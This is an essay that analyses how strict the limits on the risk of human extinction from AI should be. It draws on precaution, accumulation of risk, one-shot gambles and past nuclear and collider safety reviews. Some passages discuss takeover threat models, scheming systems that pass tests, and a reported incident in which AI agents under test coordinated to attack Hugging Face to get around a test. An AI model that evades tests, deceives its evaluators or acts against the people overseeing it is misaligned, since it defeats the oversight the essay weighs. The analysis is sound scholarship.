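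The argument against oversight assumes that the risk in each period stays high enough to add up over time. Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that AI could improve safety faster than it adds danger. They expect the balance to fluctuate, so a few dangerous periods over thousands of years could be enough to cause destruction. This is possible, but they don't show that dangerous periods would keep recurring with enough risk to make destruction likely.

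Even the strong optimist's figure of 1 in 10,000 is a thousand times Price's upper bound, but far below Aaronson's 2%. Two people who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether to build advanced AI if they set different limits.

### One release or all of them?

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied to Cappelen and colleagues that precaution may not favour a ban. A precautionary rule applies when serious harm is likely enough, but it doesn't specify whether to judge decisions one at a time or as a series. Suppose the limit on the chance of extinction is 1% and each new AI system independently adds 0.05%. Each system is within the limit if regulators judge it alone, but the total risk exceeds 1% with the 21st system and reaches nearly 5% with the hundredth. A regulator judging systems one at a time may even have to approve each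 one, since the benefits are large and the added risk is tiny.

The accumulation argument supports judging the total, but it doesn't settle how a regulator should treat the 21st developer, whose system is no more dangerous than the first. Vredenburgh adds that people often can't tell where the threshold lies, so one more system never seems to make the difference. She expects politicians to take the narrow view, as they often have with climate change.

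She also questions whether the four ways of surviving cover all the dangers. Following the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she separates decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones, in which many ordinary uses of AI gradually weaken institutions until a shock brings them down, similar to what happened to banks in 2008. A technical plateau would not remove the accumulative risks, because even limited AI systems could do this damage if institutions depended on them heavily enough.

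Cappelen and colleagues suggested that a serious accident might persuade humanity to adopt a ban, so preventing every accident could increase the long-term danger. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who deliberately allowed an accident for this purpose would be using the victims merely as a means to save others. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change policy but not bad enough to cause ruin, and nobody can reliably arrange that.

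### Doubts about the mechanism

Many sceptics reject the argument earlier, at premise 1, because they see no well-supported account of how AI would kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the risk seriously, explain that such an account would have to show something going wrong with an AI system or its use, the effects spreading very widely, attempts to stop them failing, and survivors being unable to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. People live in many places and conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill them all. A permanent loss of control might not require a disaster, since people could gradually hand over decisions until they had no realistic way to take them back. Those who argue for this possibility don't have to explain how AI would kill everyone, but they do have to explain why people could never regain control.

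Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that societies usually deal with dangers as they arise, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer and the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments can control virus-making equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and use AI for defence. He answers that institutions need time to adapt and superintelligence might not give them enough. He accepts that the case rests partly on simple models and rough reasoning, and compares it to climate science in the early 20th century, when leading scientists reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide because they trusted different models.

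Researchers are divided. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 of them, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all. Nearly half nevertheless expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. These answers are compatible, since a person can expect a good result and still see a serious chance of ruin. The sample is too small for precise conclusions.

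The lack of a detailed mechanism most weakens the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim to know what will probably happen. It matters less for Price's and Häggström's arguments, because to satisfy either of them a sceptic has to show that the chance of ruin is below a strict limit, and pointing out that the scenarios are speculative doesn't show that.

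## Does the reasoning hold for a risk taken only once?

Anyone who proposes a strict limit on the risk from AI has to justify its strictness. Gamblers and insurers can justify strict limits because they face the same danger repeatedly, but humanity may build its first superintelligence only once. A 1% risk of ruin taken once remains 1%, so the accumulation formula adds nothing to it. The Kelly criterion doesn't justify a strict limit here either, since it concerns growth over a long series of bets.

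A one-shot risk is one that people take only once, with no chance to learn from a failure and try again. Sensible people take such risks. For example, a patient with a failing heart may choose an operation that kills 1 patient in 100. A thousand such operations would almost certainly kill her, but she needs only one, so the risk from repeating it is no reason to refuse.

The objection shows only that repetition can't be the reason for rejecting a 1% chance of extinction. It doesn't make that risk acceptable, because with 8 billion people alive, it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Defenders of the "avoid ruin" principle have four possible replies, which support different versions of it.

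### One launch leads to another

Taleb and colleagues answer that a one-off risk rarely stays one-off, because the reasons for accepting a small risk of ruin today will also justify accepting another of the same size tomorrow. On this view, people should judge the policy of accepting such risks rather than each decision alone. Suppose governments allow any AI launch with a 1% chance of ruin. After 20 independent launches the total risk is 18%, and after 69 it passes 50%.

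A reason for taking one risk applies to the next only if that risk offers a similar benefit. Once cured, the heart patient has no reason to repeat the operation. If superintelligence could end most disease, the first system would bring that benefit and a second might add little. But a company that launches a model because its rivals are about to launch theirs will have the same reason to launch another next year. Taleb and colleagues' reply therefore works well against the argument from rivalry but poorly against the argument from curing disease.

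The answer also depends on how the risk changes over time. The table shows the total chance of ruin when the first launch carries a 1% risk and later launches follow one of four patterns.

| Risk at later launches | Total after 20 launches | Total after 100 | Total after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 18% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 1% divided by the number of the launch | 3.5% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
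| Halves each time | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Rises by a tenth each time | 44% | Certain | Certain |

Humanity has some chance of surviving an endless series of launches only if the individual risks add up to a finite sum, as they do in the halving series. In the second row, where the risk is 0.5% at the second launch and 0.1% at the tenth, the sum grows without limit, so ruin is certain eventually. But that certainty has no practical importance, because the cumulative chance of ruin reaches 50% only after about 10^30 launches.

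For AI, people dispute whether the risk rises or falls with each new system. Developers learn from each system, which should lower the risk of the next one, but the next one is also more capable, which should raise it. The accumulation formula can't show which effect is larger.

### The urn of inventions

The exposures can include inventions other than AI systems. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe compare each new invention to drawing a ball from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they turned out to be hard to make. If a bomb had needed only glass, metal and an electric current, they suggest, the destruction would have continued until nobody could make more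 bombs.

If humanity keeps drawing from an urn that contains a black ball, it will presumably draw that ball eventually. But people don't know what the urn contains, and safe draws are some evidence that black balls are rare. Suppose someone starts by assuming that every possible share of black balls is equally likely. After 999 safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1 in 1,001. The chance of at least one black ball in the following 1,000 draws is still 50%. It would be 63% if the risk were known to stay at 1 in 1,001, but each further safe draw lowers the estimated risk.

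This calculation assumes that future inventions will resemble past ones, which is doubtful for a technology meant to exceed human intelligence. It also has the same problem as inferring safety from life's long survival on Earth, because if an earlier invention had wiped out humanity, no one would be here to count it.

Whether a technology is a black ball also depends on the society that develops it. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", as *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes it, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semianarchic default condition". He uses that term for a world with little capacity for preventive policing or global government, in which some people would do harm if they could. A society that improved its safeguards could keep developing technology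 at lower risk.

A limit on the total chance of ruin should therefore apply to all dangerous inventions combined. If people will accept at most a 1% chance of ruin from all future technology, and AI alone carries a 1% chance, then synthetic biology and other inventions can't add any risk. The urn argument supports singling out AI only if AI is more likely than other inventions to be a black ball.

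### State risks and transition risks

The argument that risk adds up over time fits some dangers better than others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks, which he called "step risks". A state risk grows with the time people spend in a situation. Asteroid impacts are an example, and so is nuclear war for as long as countries keep their arsenals. A transition risk arises once, during a move from one situation to another, such as landing a plane.

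For a state risk, each year counts as one exposure in the accumulation formula. If dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the total is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. If building superintelligence carried a 5% chance of ruin but would end the other dangers for good, accumulation would be an argument for building it at some point, because refusing that single risk forever would mean accepting a larger total.

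Anyone who argues against AI on the grounds that risk accumulates therefore has to show that AI would leave a lasting danger. It might, if people had to supervise thousands of powerful systems for centuries and any of them could go disastrously wrong. AI would then be a state risk as well as a transition risk.

### The time of perils

Many people who worry about extinction believe that the danger is high now but will soon fall. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 6. Like the astronomer Carl Sagan, he thinks humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that humanity could be fairly safe once its wisdom catches up. Sagan called this dangerous period the "time of perils".

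The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the current period of high extinction risk will end soon. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a 20% risk per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

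If people could remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, the first figure would rise from four to five and the second from 999 to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases, because surviving this century only gets humanity into the next one, where it faces the same danger. The gain is larger if later centuries are better than earlier ones, but at a 20% risk it stays modest. Even if value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century.

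The result changes if the danger passes. The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one. It uses a risk of 20% per century during the time of perils.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
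| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever he does, so he may as well enjoy the time he has.

Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting a short time of perils inconclusive. If powerful technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad replies that the likely gains are too small. Uniting the world would make extinction matter at most 20 times more to a government that already represents 5% of the world's population.

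He takes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. According to a comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, this result depends on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast. The model also treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear AI and engineered diseases blame technology. Safety research can also add risks; for example, technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

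Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for instance by helping a single authority to manage every other danger. That possibility matters most here, because AI would then be a risk taken once rather than one of a long series. His doubts about wisdom, economic growth and space settlement don't apply to it.

The accumulation argument conflicts with Taleb and colleagues' claim that ruin is an infinite loss, and Thorstad's model shows that it also conflicts with the claim that the loss is finite but enormous. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, extinction today would deprive humanity of only four centuries on average. If the risk soon falls to almost nothing, the loss would be far greater, but repeated exposure to the risk would no longer make extinction certain.

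Taleb and colleagues' reply still supports limiting the total chance of ruin from a whole programme of launches or inventions. It does not justify refusing every risk of ruin, because if the risks start small and shrink fast enough, their total can be as small as one likes.

### What a success would have to be worth

Ruin also differs from other losses because it closes off every later choice, and this is true the first time as much as the hundredth. A short calculation shows how much that matters. Let V be the value of the future if people decline a gamble, G the extra value if they accept and succeed, and zero the value of ruin. Accepting has an expected value of (1 − p)(V + G). This is more than V only if

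p < G / (V + G)

The tolerable risk depends on how large the gain is compared with what people already have.

| Gain from success, as a share of V | Highest tolerable chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 1,000% | 90.9% |

The formula explains why Häggström's taxi passengers refuse the jump, without assuming that the risk is repeated or the loss is infinite. If each expects to live another 40 years, five minutes is about one part in 4.2 million of the time each stands to lose. They should therefore refuse the jump at any risk above 1 in 4.2 million, and a 1% risk is about 42,000 times that limit.

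The formula also shows how demanding the strictest limits are. Price's upper bound of 1 in 10 million follows from it only if V is about 10 million times G. For a person with 40 years left, a gain that small would be worth about two minutes of life. Few people who want to build superintelligence expect so small a gain, though some people who oppose building it may.

Counting future generations does not automatically make V much larger than G. If humanity has a million years ahead and AI would make every one of them 5% better, both V and G grow with the length of the future, and the tolerable risk remains 4.8%. But if people would eventually get the same benefits without taking the risk, the tolerable risk depends on how long the future is. If AI only brought the benefits forward, and this were worth 50 extra years at today's standard, the tolerable risk would be 1 in 20,000 for a future of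 a million years. In Thorstad's model with a constant 20% risk per century, the expected future is only 400 years, and the tolerable risk would be 11%.

The loss can also be smaller or larger than V. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome even if people survive and prosper. If such a future is worth half of V, the loss is only the other half, and a 5% gain justifies a risk of up to 9.1%. A future worse than extinction would lower the acceptable risk.

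The formula accounts for the loss of future choices through V. A society that declines the gamble today can usually accept it later, so V should include the value of that opportunity. Suppose the future is worth 1 without the system and 1.1 if the system succeeds. If people could only build it now or never, they should accept any risk below 9.1%. But if waiting would reduce the risk to 1% without causing any losses, the later gamble would be worth 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089, and building now would be better only if the risk were already below 1%. Waiting does cause losses, including the people who die in the meantime, and these raise the limit above 1%.

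All of this belongs to the finite-cost version of the principle. It explains why people may refuse a risk of ruin that would be trivial if they could recover from it. It supports a ban on every such risk only if V is vastly larger than G, and anyone who claims that V is that large has to argue for it.

### Getting it right the first time

So far p has been a number that people know or can estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares think that having only one try at alignment is itself a reason to expect a high p. According to *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they divide AI development into a time Before any system could kill everyone and a time After. They argue that nobody can test whether alignment carries over to the conditions After without risking everyone's life.

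Soares defended this view in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. He said that even if developers worked together on one careful project, it would still kill everyone, because people's first theories are always slightly wrong and "you don't get retries". He compared testing an AI to choosing a dictator by watching a candidate run a small village for a week. Honest and scheming candidates would both behave well, so the test would reveal little about what a candidate would do with an army.

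The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* draws the same lesson from space probes. The Mars Observer, launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million, flew for 330 days and fell silent three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, gathered in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers on the ground had not caught a fault that developed during the flight, and they could not repair the probe in space, though they could build another.

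In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that having only one trial isn't worrying in itself. A person who sips from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if the water contains a deadly poison, but nobody minds because the chance of poison is so small. People have also done very complex things successfully on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, by practising under similar but less dangerous conditions. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* notes that engineers don't need to build the same bridge 100 times.

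The dispute is therefore about how much developers can learn beforehand. Christiano, quoted in a reader's comment on *Irretrievability*, accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects them to learn a lot. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's research blog, similarly proposes that developers concentrate on catching and correcting misaligned systems even if they can't solve alignment.

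How much developers learn from a test depends on how differently safe and dangerous systems behave in it. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous, and that a safe system passes their test 99% of the time. If a dangerous system passes half the time, one pass lowers their estimate to about 5%, and ten independent passes lower it to about 1 in 8,000. If a dangerous system can recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, one pass lowers the estimate only to 9.6%. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on something like the second assumption, and Christiano's depends on something like the first.

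In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Humanity survived this serious failure, and developers can study it before systems are more powerful, as Christiano's position predicts. But the agents were trying to get around a test, and tests are less informative when systems do that, which supports Soares. The attack happened Before, so it is only indirect evidence about what would happen After.

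A warning is also useful only if people respond to it. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people may now reframe or dismiss an event that would once have united a country. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave some questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman system. One survivable incident can't settle that question, because learning from failures takes time and nobody knows how much time there will be.

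There might be no single critical try. Carlsmith places the danger at the point where AI could kill or disempower everyone if it tried, which could come about in several ways. One system might be able to do it alone, several might be able to do it by coordinating, or many might seek power separately but so close together in time that people couldn't deal with each in turn. He thinks people could prevent the first situation by keeping any one system from becoming too powerful compared with the rest of the world. The others are harder to avoid, because people may need some AI systems to guard against others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted together, so coordination is a realistic possibility.

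Soares says his view doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving at a single moment. If power stays spread across many systems, developers avoid betting everything on one launch, but people then have to keep those systems in check year after year. The danger is then a state risk, so the accumulation argument applies.

The lack of a second try is a reason to limit the probability of ruin, and to make developers meet that limit before a system becomes powerful enough to cause ruin. Counting accidents would be a useless way for regulators to check the limit, because no one could recover from the first ruinous accident. The argument can't support zero tolerance, which would also forbid everyday acts that carry a tiny risk, such as drinking bottled water.

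### Probabilities without a track record

The objection that began this section assumed that a 1% risk is meaningful even when it is taken only once. In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that a probability describes how often something happens in the long run, so a single event has no probability. He then imagined a man who must draw one card from either of two packs, one with 25 red cards and 1 black, the other with 25 black and 1 red. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. The man should obviously choose the first pack, but he will draw only once, so he can't justify that choice by its long-run results.

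Peirce concluded that a rational person must care about more than his own fate. In his view, a person's single gamble is one of countless gambles by a community that goes on without limit, and the community does better if its members choose the better odds. This is a reasonable answer for most one-off risks, but it fails for extinction, because the gamble could end the community whose long run was supposed to justify the choice. Peirce admitted that nothing guarantees humanity will last forever, and he could only hope that it would.

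Most modern decision theorists avoid the problem by treating a probability as a person's degree of confidence. On this view, the man prefers the first pack because he is more confident of drawing red from it, and this doesn't require a long run of draws. A person can also have a degree of confidence that humans will go extinct, but that confidence can be poorly founded. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days can check whether it rained on about a hundred of them, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction that way. Past cases don't settle the matter either, because people can choose which ones to compare with AI. AI looks fairly safe if it is compared with earlier new technologies, but much less safe if it is compared with the arrival of a more intelligent competitor.

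This is one reason Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction. They describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but call it conceptual shorthand because neither can be measured on an agreed scale. Some of the separate steps towards catastrophe that they examine, such as whether an agent can leave an isolated environment, do have a track record.

One response to deep uncertainty, in which nobody can agree on the probabilities, is to average over the competing views. This favours caution, because a person who finds the optimists more convincing should still decline the risk unless he is confident that the pessimists are wrong. If a success would add 5% to the value of the future, the tolerable risk is 4.8%. A person who gives 90% of his confidence to the view that AI carries no risk, and 10% to the view that it carries a 60% risk, has an average of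 6% and should decline. But he should also average over views of the benefits, and a small chance that AI would save humanity from extinction by some other cause could raise the tolerable risk just as sharply.

Taleb and colleagues prefer to ask whether global harm is possible, without estimating how likely it is. They describe their method as relying on "probability theory without computing probabilities". This suits someone who knows nothing about the chances, but people usually know something. They can tell the risk of a new AI system from the risk of a new bottle of water, and Taleb and colleagues themselves treat some risks as practically zero.

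Of the four replies, this one comes closest to supporting zero tolerance, but only under Gardiner's conditions for choosing by the worst case. Two of them may hold for AI, since people lack reliable probabilities and one possible outcome is unacceptable. Another condition is that people care little about further gains, which is doubtful if AI could cure diseases that kill millions of people a year. Gardiner's principle also can't settle the choice if a society without superintelligence could still destroy itself in other ways.

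A probability limit can still be used under deep uncertainty if people apply it to the upper end of the range of credible estimates. With a limit of 2%, a project with estimates from 0.1% to 1% would pass, but one with estimates from 0.1% to 20% would not. Developers could then gain permission by narrowing the range until its upper end fell below the limit, even if nobody agreed on a single figure. People would still have to decide which estimates are credible, and well-informed people disagree about that too in the case of AI.

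## How were earlier one-off technological dangers judged?

Physicists have twice had to judge the risk of a global catastrophe without a trial run, first before the earliest nuclear explosion and later before they started new particle colliders. They had no past disasters to count, so they used theory to argue that the disaster could not happen or that, if it could, it would already have happened somewhere in nature.

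### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Some physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat that could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Emil Konopinski and others at Los Alamos did the calculations before the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote them up in 1946 in report LA-602.

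The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss occurs because hot nuclei heat electrons, which then give off radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes instead of warming the air nearby.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed the worst, that nuclei reacted whenever they touched and that all the energy released stayed where it was produced. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at just over 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. Reaching that temperature would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned. In a fireball that large, the escaping radiation would also have taken extra energy from the electrons.

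The report called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but gave no probability. It also acknowledged that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that the air might burn in some less simple way. Time reported that Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In 1991 he called it "incredibly impossible". But the Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes James Conant, one of the project's leaders, whose first thought on seeing the flash at Trinity was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

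### Three chances in a million

The famous three-in-a-million figure comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, which the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* on 8 March 1959. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would let the work proceed only if the chance of catastrophe was below that figure. The calculations supposedly put it slightly lower.

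The physicist Adrian Kent examined the claim in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) and found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could derive such a figure. In 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". But Compton apparently never corrected the article, so Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and considered a risk of about that size barely acceptable.

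The figure of three in a million is therefore worthless as an estimate of the risk, though it may record the limit that Compton had in mind. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths. (The "Compton constant" proposed for AI is named after this story.) However, Compton did not stick to one version of the "avoid ruin" principle. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, that means accepting no risk at all, not even three in a million. By the time of the test, Nazi slavery was also no longer the alternative, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

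### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. While trying to calm fears about black holes, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned the possibility that the collider could create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his comment set off a surge of press inquiries.

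The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that existing evidence, theory or both "firmly excluded" every scenario. A strangelet disaster required four separate conditions that experts considered unlikely. The reviewers also cited the Moon's survival as evidence. Cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei there, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years. They estimated that if RHIC were going to make one dangerous strangelet, collisions on the Moon should already have made about 10^17.

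The comparison with the Moon has a gap, because a cosmic ray hits the Moon at great speed, so whatever it creates also moves fast and may break up before it can do harm. Head-on collisions in a collider can leave their products almost at rest. If strangelets formed only in head-on collisions, the Moon's survival would not be evidence that the collider was safe. A group at CERN, the European laboratory that was planning similar experiments, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the resulting strangelets would end up in stars and make them explode. From the number of exploding stars that astronomers observe, the group calculated that RHIC had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years.

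Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero but objected that these limits were too weak to show it. With 6 billion people alive, the CERN limit allowed 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the revised paper by Busza and colleagues allowed 60,000. The first version had put that limit at 1 in 10,000 and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent later suggested how they might have made this mistake. On their most cautious assumptions, if disaster at RHIC were certain, the Moon would have been exposed to about 10,000 killer strangelets in its lifetime and could hardly have survived. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have been exposed to only one on average and would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence that disaster at RHIC was not certain, but very weak evidence against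 a 1-in-10,000 risk.

The CERN group made a similar mistake when it said that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Its own limit allows up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time. After Kent criticised their paper, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient.

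### How low is low enough?

Kent proposed a limit of his own, based on British rules for nuclear waste. The rules required the risk from certain rare events to stay below 1 in a million a year, and such an event would typically kill about five people. For a disaster that kills 6 billion people to cause no more expected deaths than one of these events, its chance must be below about 10^−15 a year. Counting the people who could live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 10^−22.

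The first step is open to question. The British rule limits the risk to each person in the most exposed group, and a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction would not exceed that limit for anyone. Kent reaches his much stricter limit by adding up deaths across the whole population. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called multiplying the probability by the world's population "absurd". Kent's position is stronger, because a regulator who ignored the number of people at risk would treat the end of humanity as no worse than a leak that endangered one village. But his limit is sound only if the rule he started from is sound.

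He partly accepted another objection, that he had left out the benefits of research, which might save lives in ways nobody can foresee. But he answered that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, whatever the scientific value.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. That threshold is a million times looser than the limit of 10^−15. Kent rejected the idea that one danger justifies adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by pointing out how many people die anyway.

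### Cosmic rays and dead stars

By 2008 CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and public concern had moved to black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth and 10^31 in the visible universe. Slow-moving products again prevented a direct comparison, so the case against black holes had several layers:

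1. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC can't make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, it might make microscopic ones, but physicists expect these to evaporate at once.
2. Nobody has observed this evaporation. If it doesn't happen, most of the black holes should carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped charged ones made by cosmic rays, and both have survived.
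3. If the black holes were stable and also had no charge, fast ones could pass through the Earth, but a slow one from the LHC might stay. It would then either grow too slowly to matter or grow fast enough that similar black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. These dead stars are so dense that they stop even fast black holes, and astronomers still observe old ones.

For the LHC to be dangerous, all three layers would have to fail. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the last one rests on eight white dwarfs, fewer observations than the huge numbers suggest. Four of the five reviewers also worked at CERN, whose management had commissioned the review.

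Dead stars have one advantage over the Earth and the Moon as evidence. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be left to observe its destruction. This problem hardly arises with a distant white dwarf, because people on Earth would still have been alive to notice its destruction. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the earlier collider reviews had overlooked the problem. They corrected for it with a model of when planets form and still put the risk from colliders below 10^−12 a year.

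### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ellis and colleagues gave no probability for a disaster, but Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, has spoken of less than 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a number holds only if the physics behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two questions with a standard rule of probability:

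true risk = (risk if the analysis is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster if the report is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the report is sound and disaster happens anyway is just under 1 in a billion. The chance that the report is flawed and disaster happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The total would still be 1 in a million if the reported risk were 10^−40.

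Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, so one in a thousand is not a pessimistic error rate. The CERN group's strangelet argument had about 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent argued that researchers routinely drop an idea that has a 1% chance of being right, but that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when they are trying to exclude the end of the world.

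The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the analysis is flawed. The table shows the true risk when the reported risk is 1 in a billion.

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Disaster then has a 1-in-1,000 chance | Disaster then has a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 1 billion |

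If a safety argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the overall risk can be a thousand times the reported risk or only double it. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues assume a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. To stay within that limit, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they think nobody should assume it is that low without a substantive argument.

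Ord and colleagues may ask too much here. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the disaster likely, because the other reasons for doubting it remain. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw, and their corrected limit on the risk was still tiny. But Ord and colleagues are right that a review should address whether its argument could be flawed, and that a second, independent argument is more useful than a more precise estimate from the first.

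One objection is that if every analysis might be wrong, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no one has described how it could, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel out. The risks don't cancel out for strangelets, because physicists had described how they could destroy the world.

### Castle Bravo

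On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. (Other accounts give different forecasts. Ord and colleagues give 4 to 8 megatons, and the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* cites an April 1954 press report that gave 4 to 6.) The bomb contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 for fuel and thought lithium-7 would do nothing, but the lithium-7 turned into tritium, another fusion fuel. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

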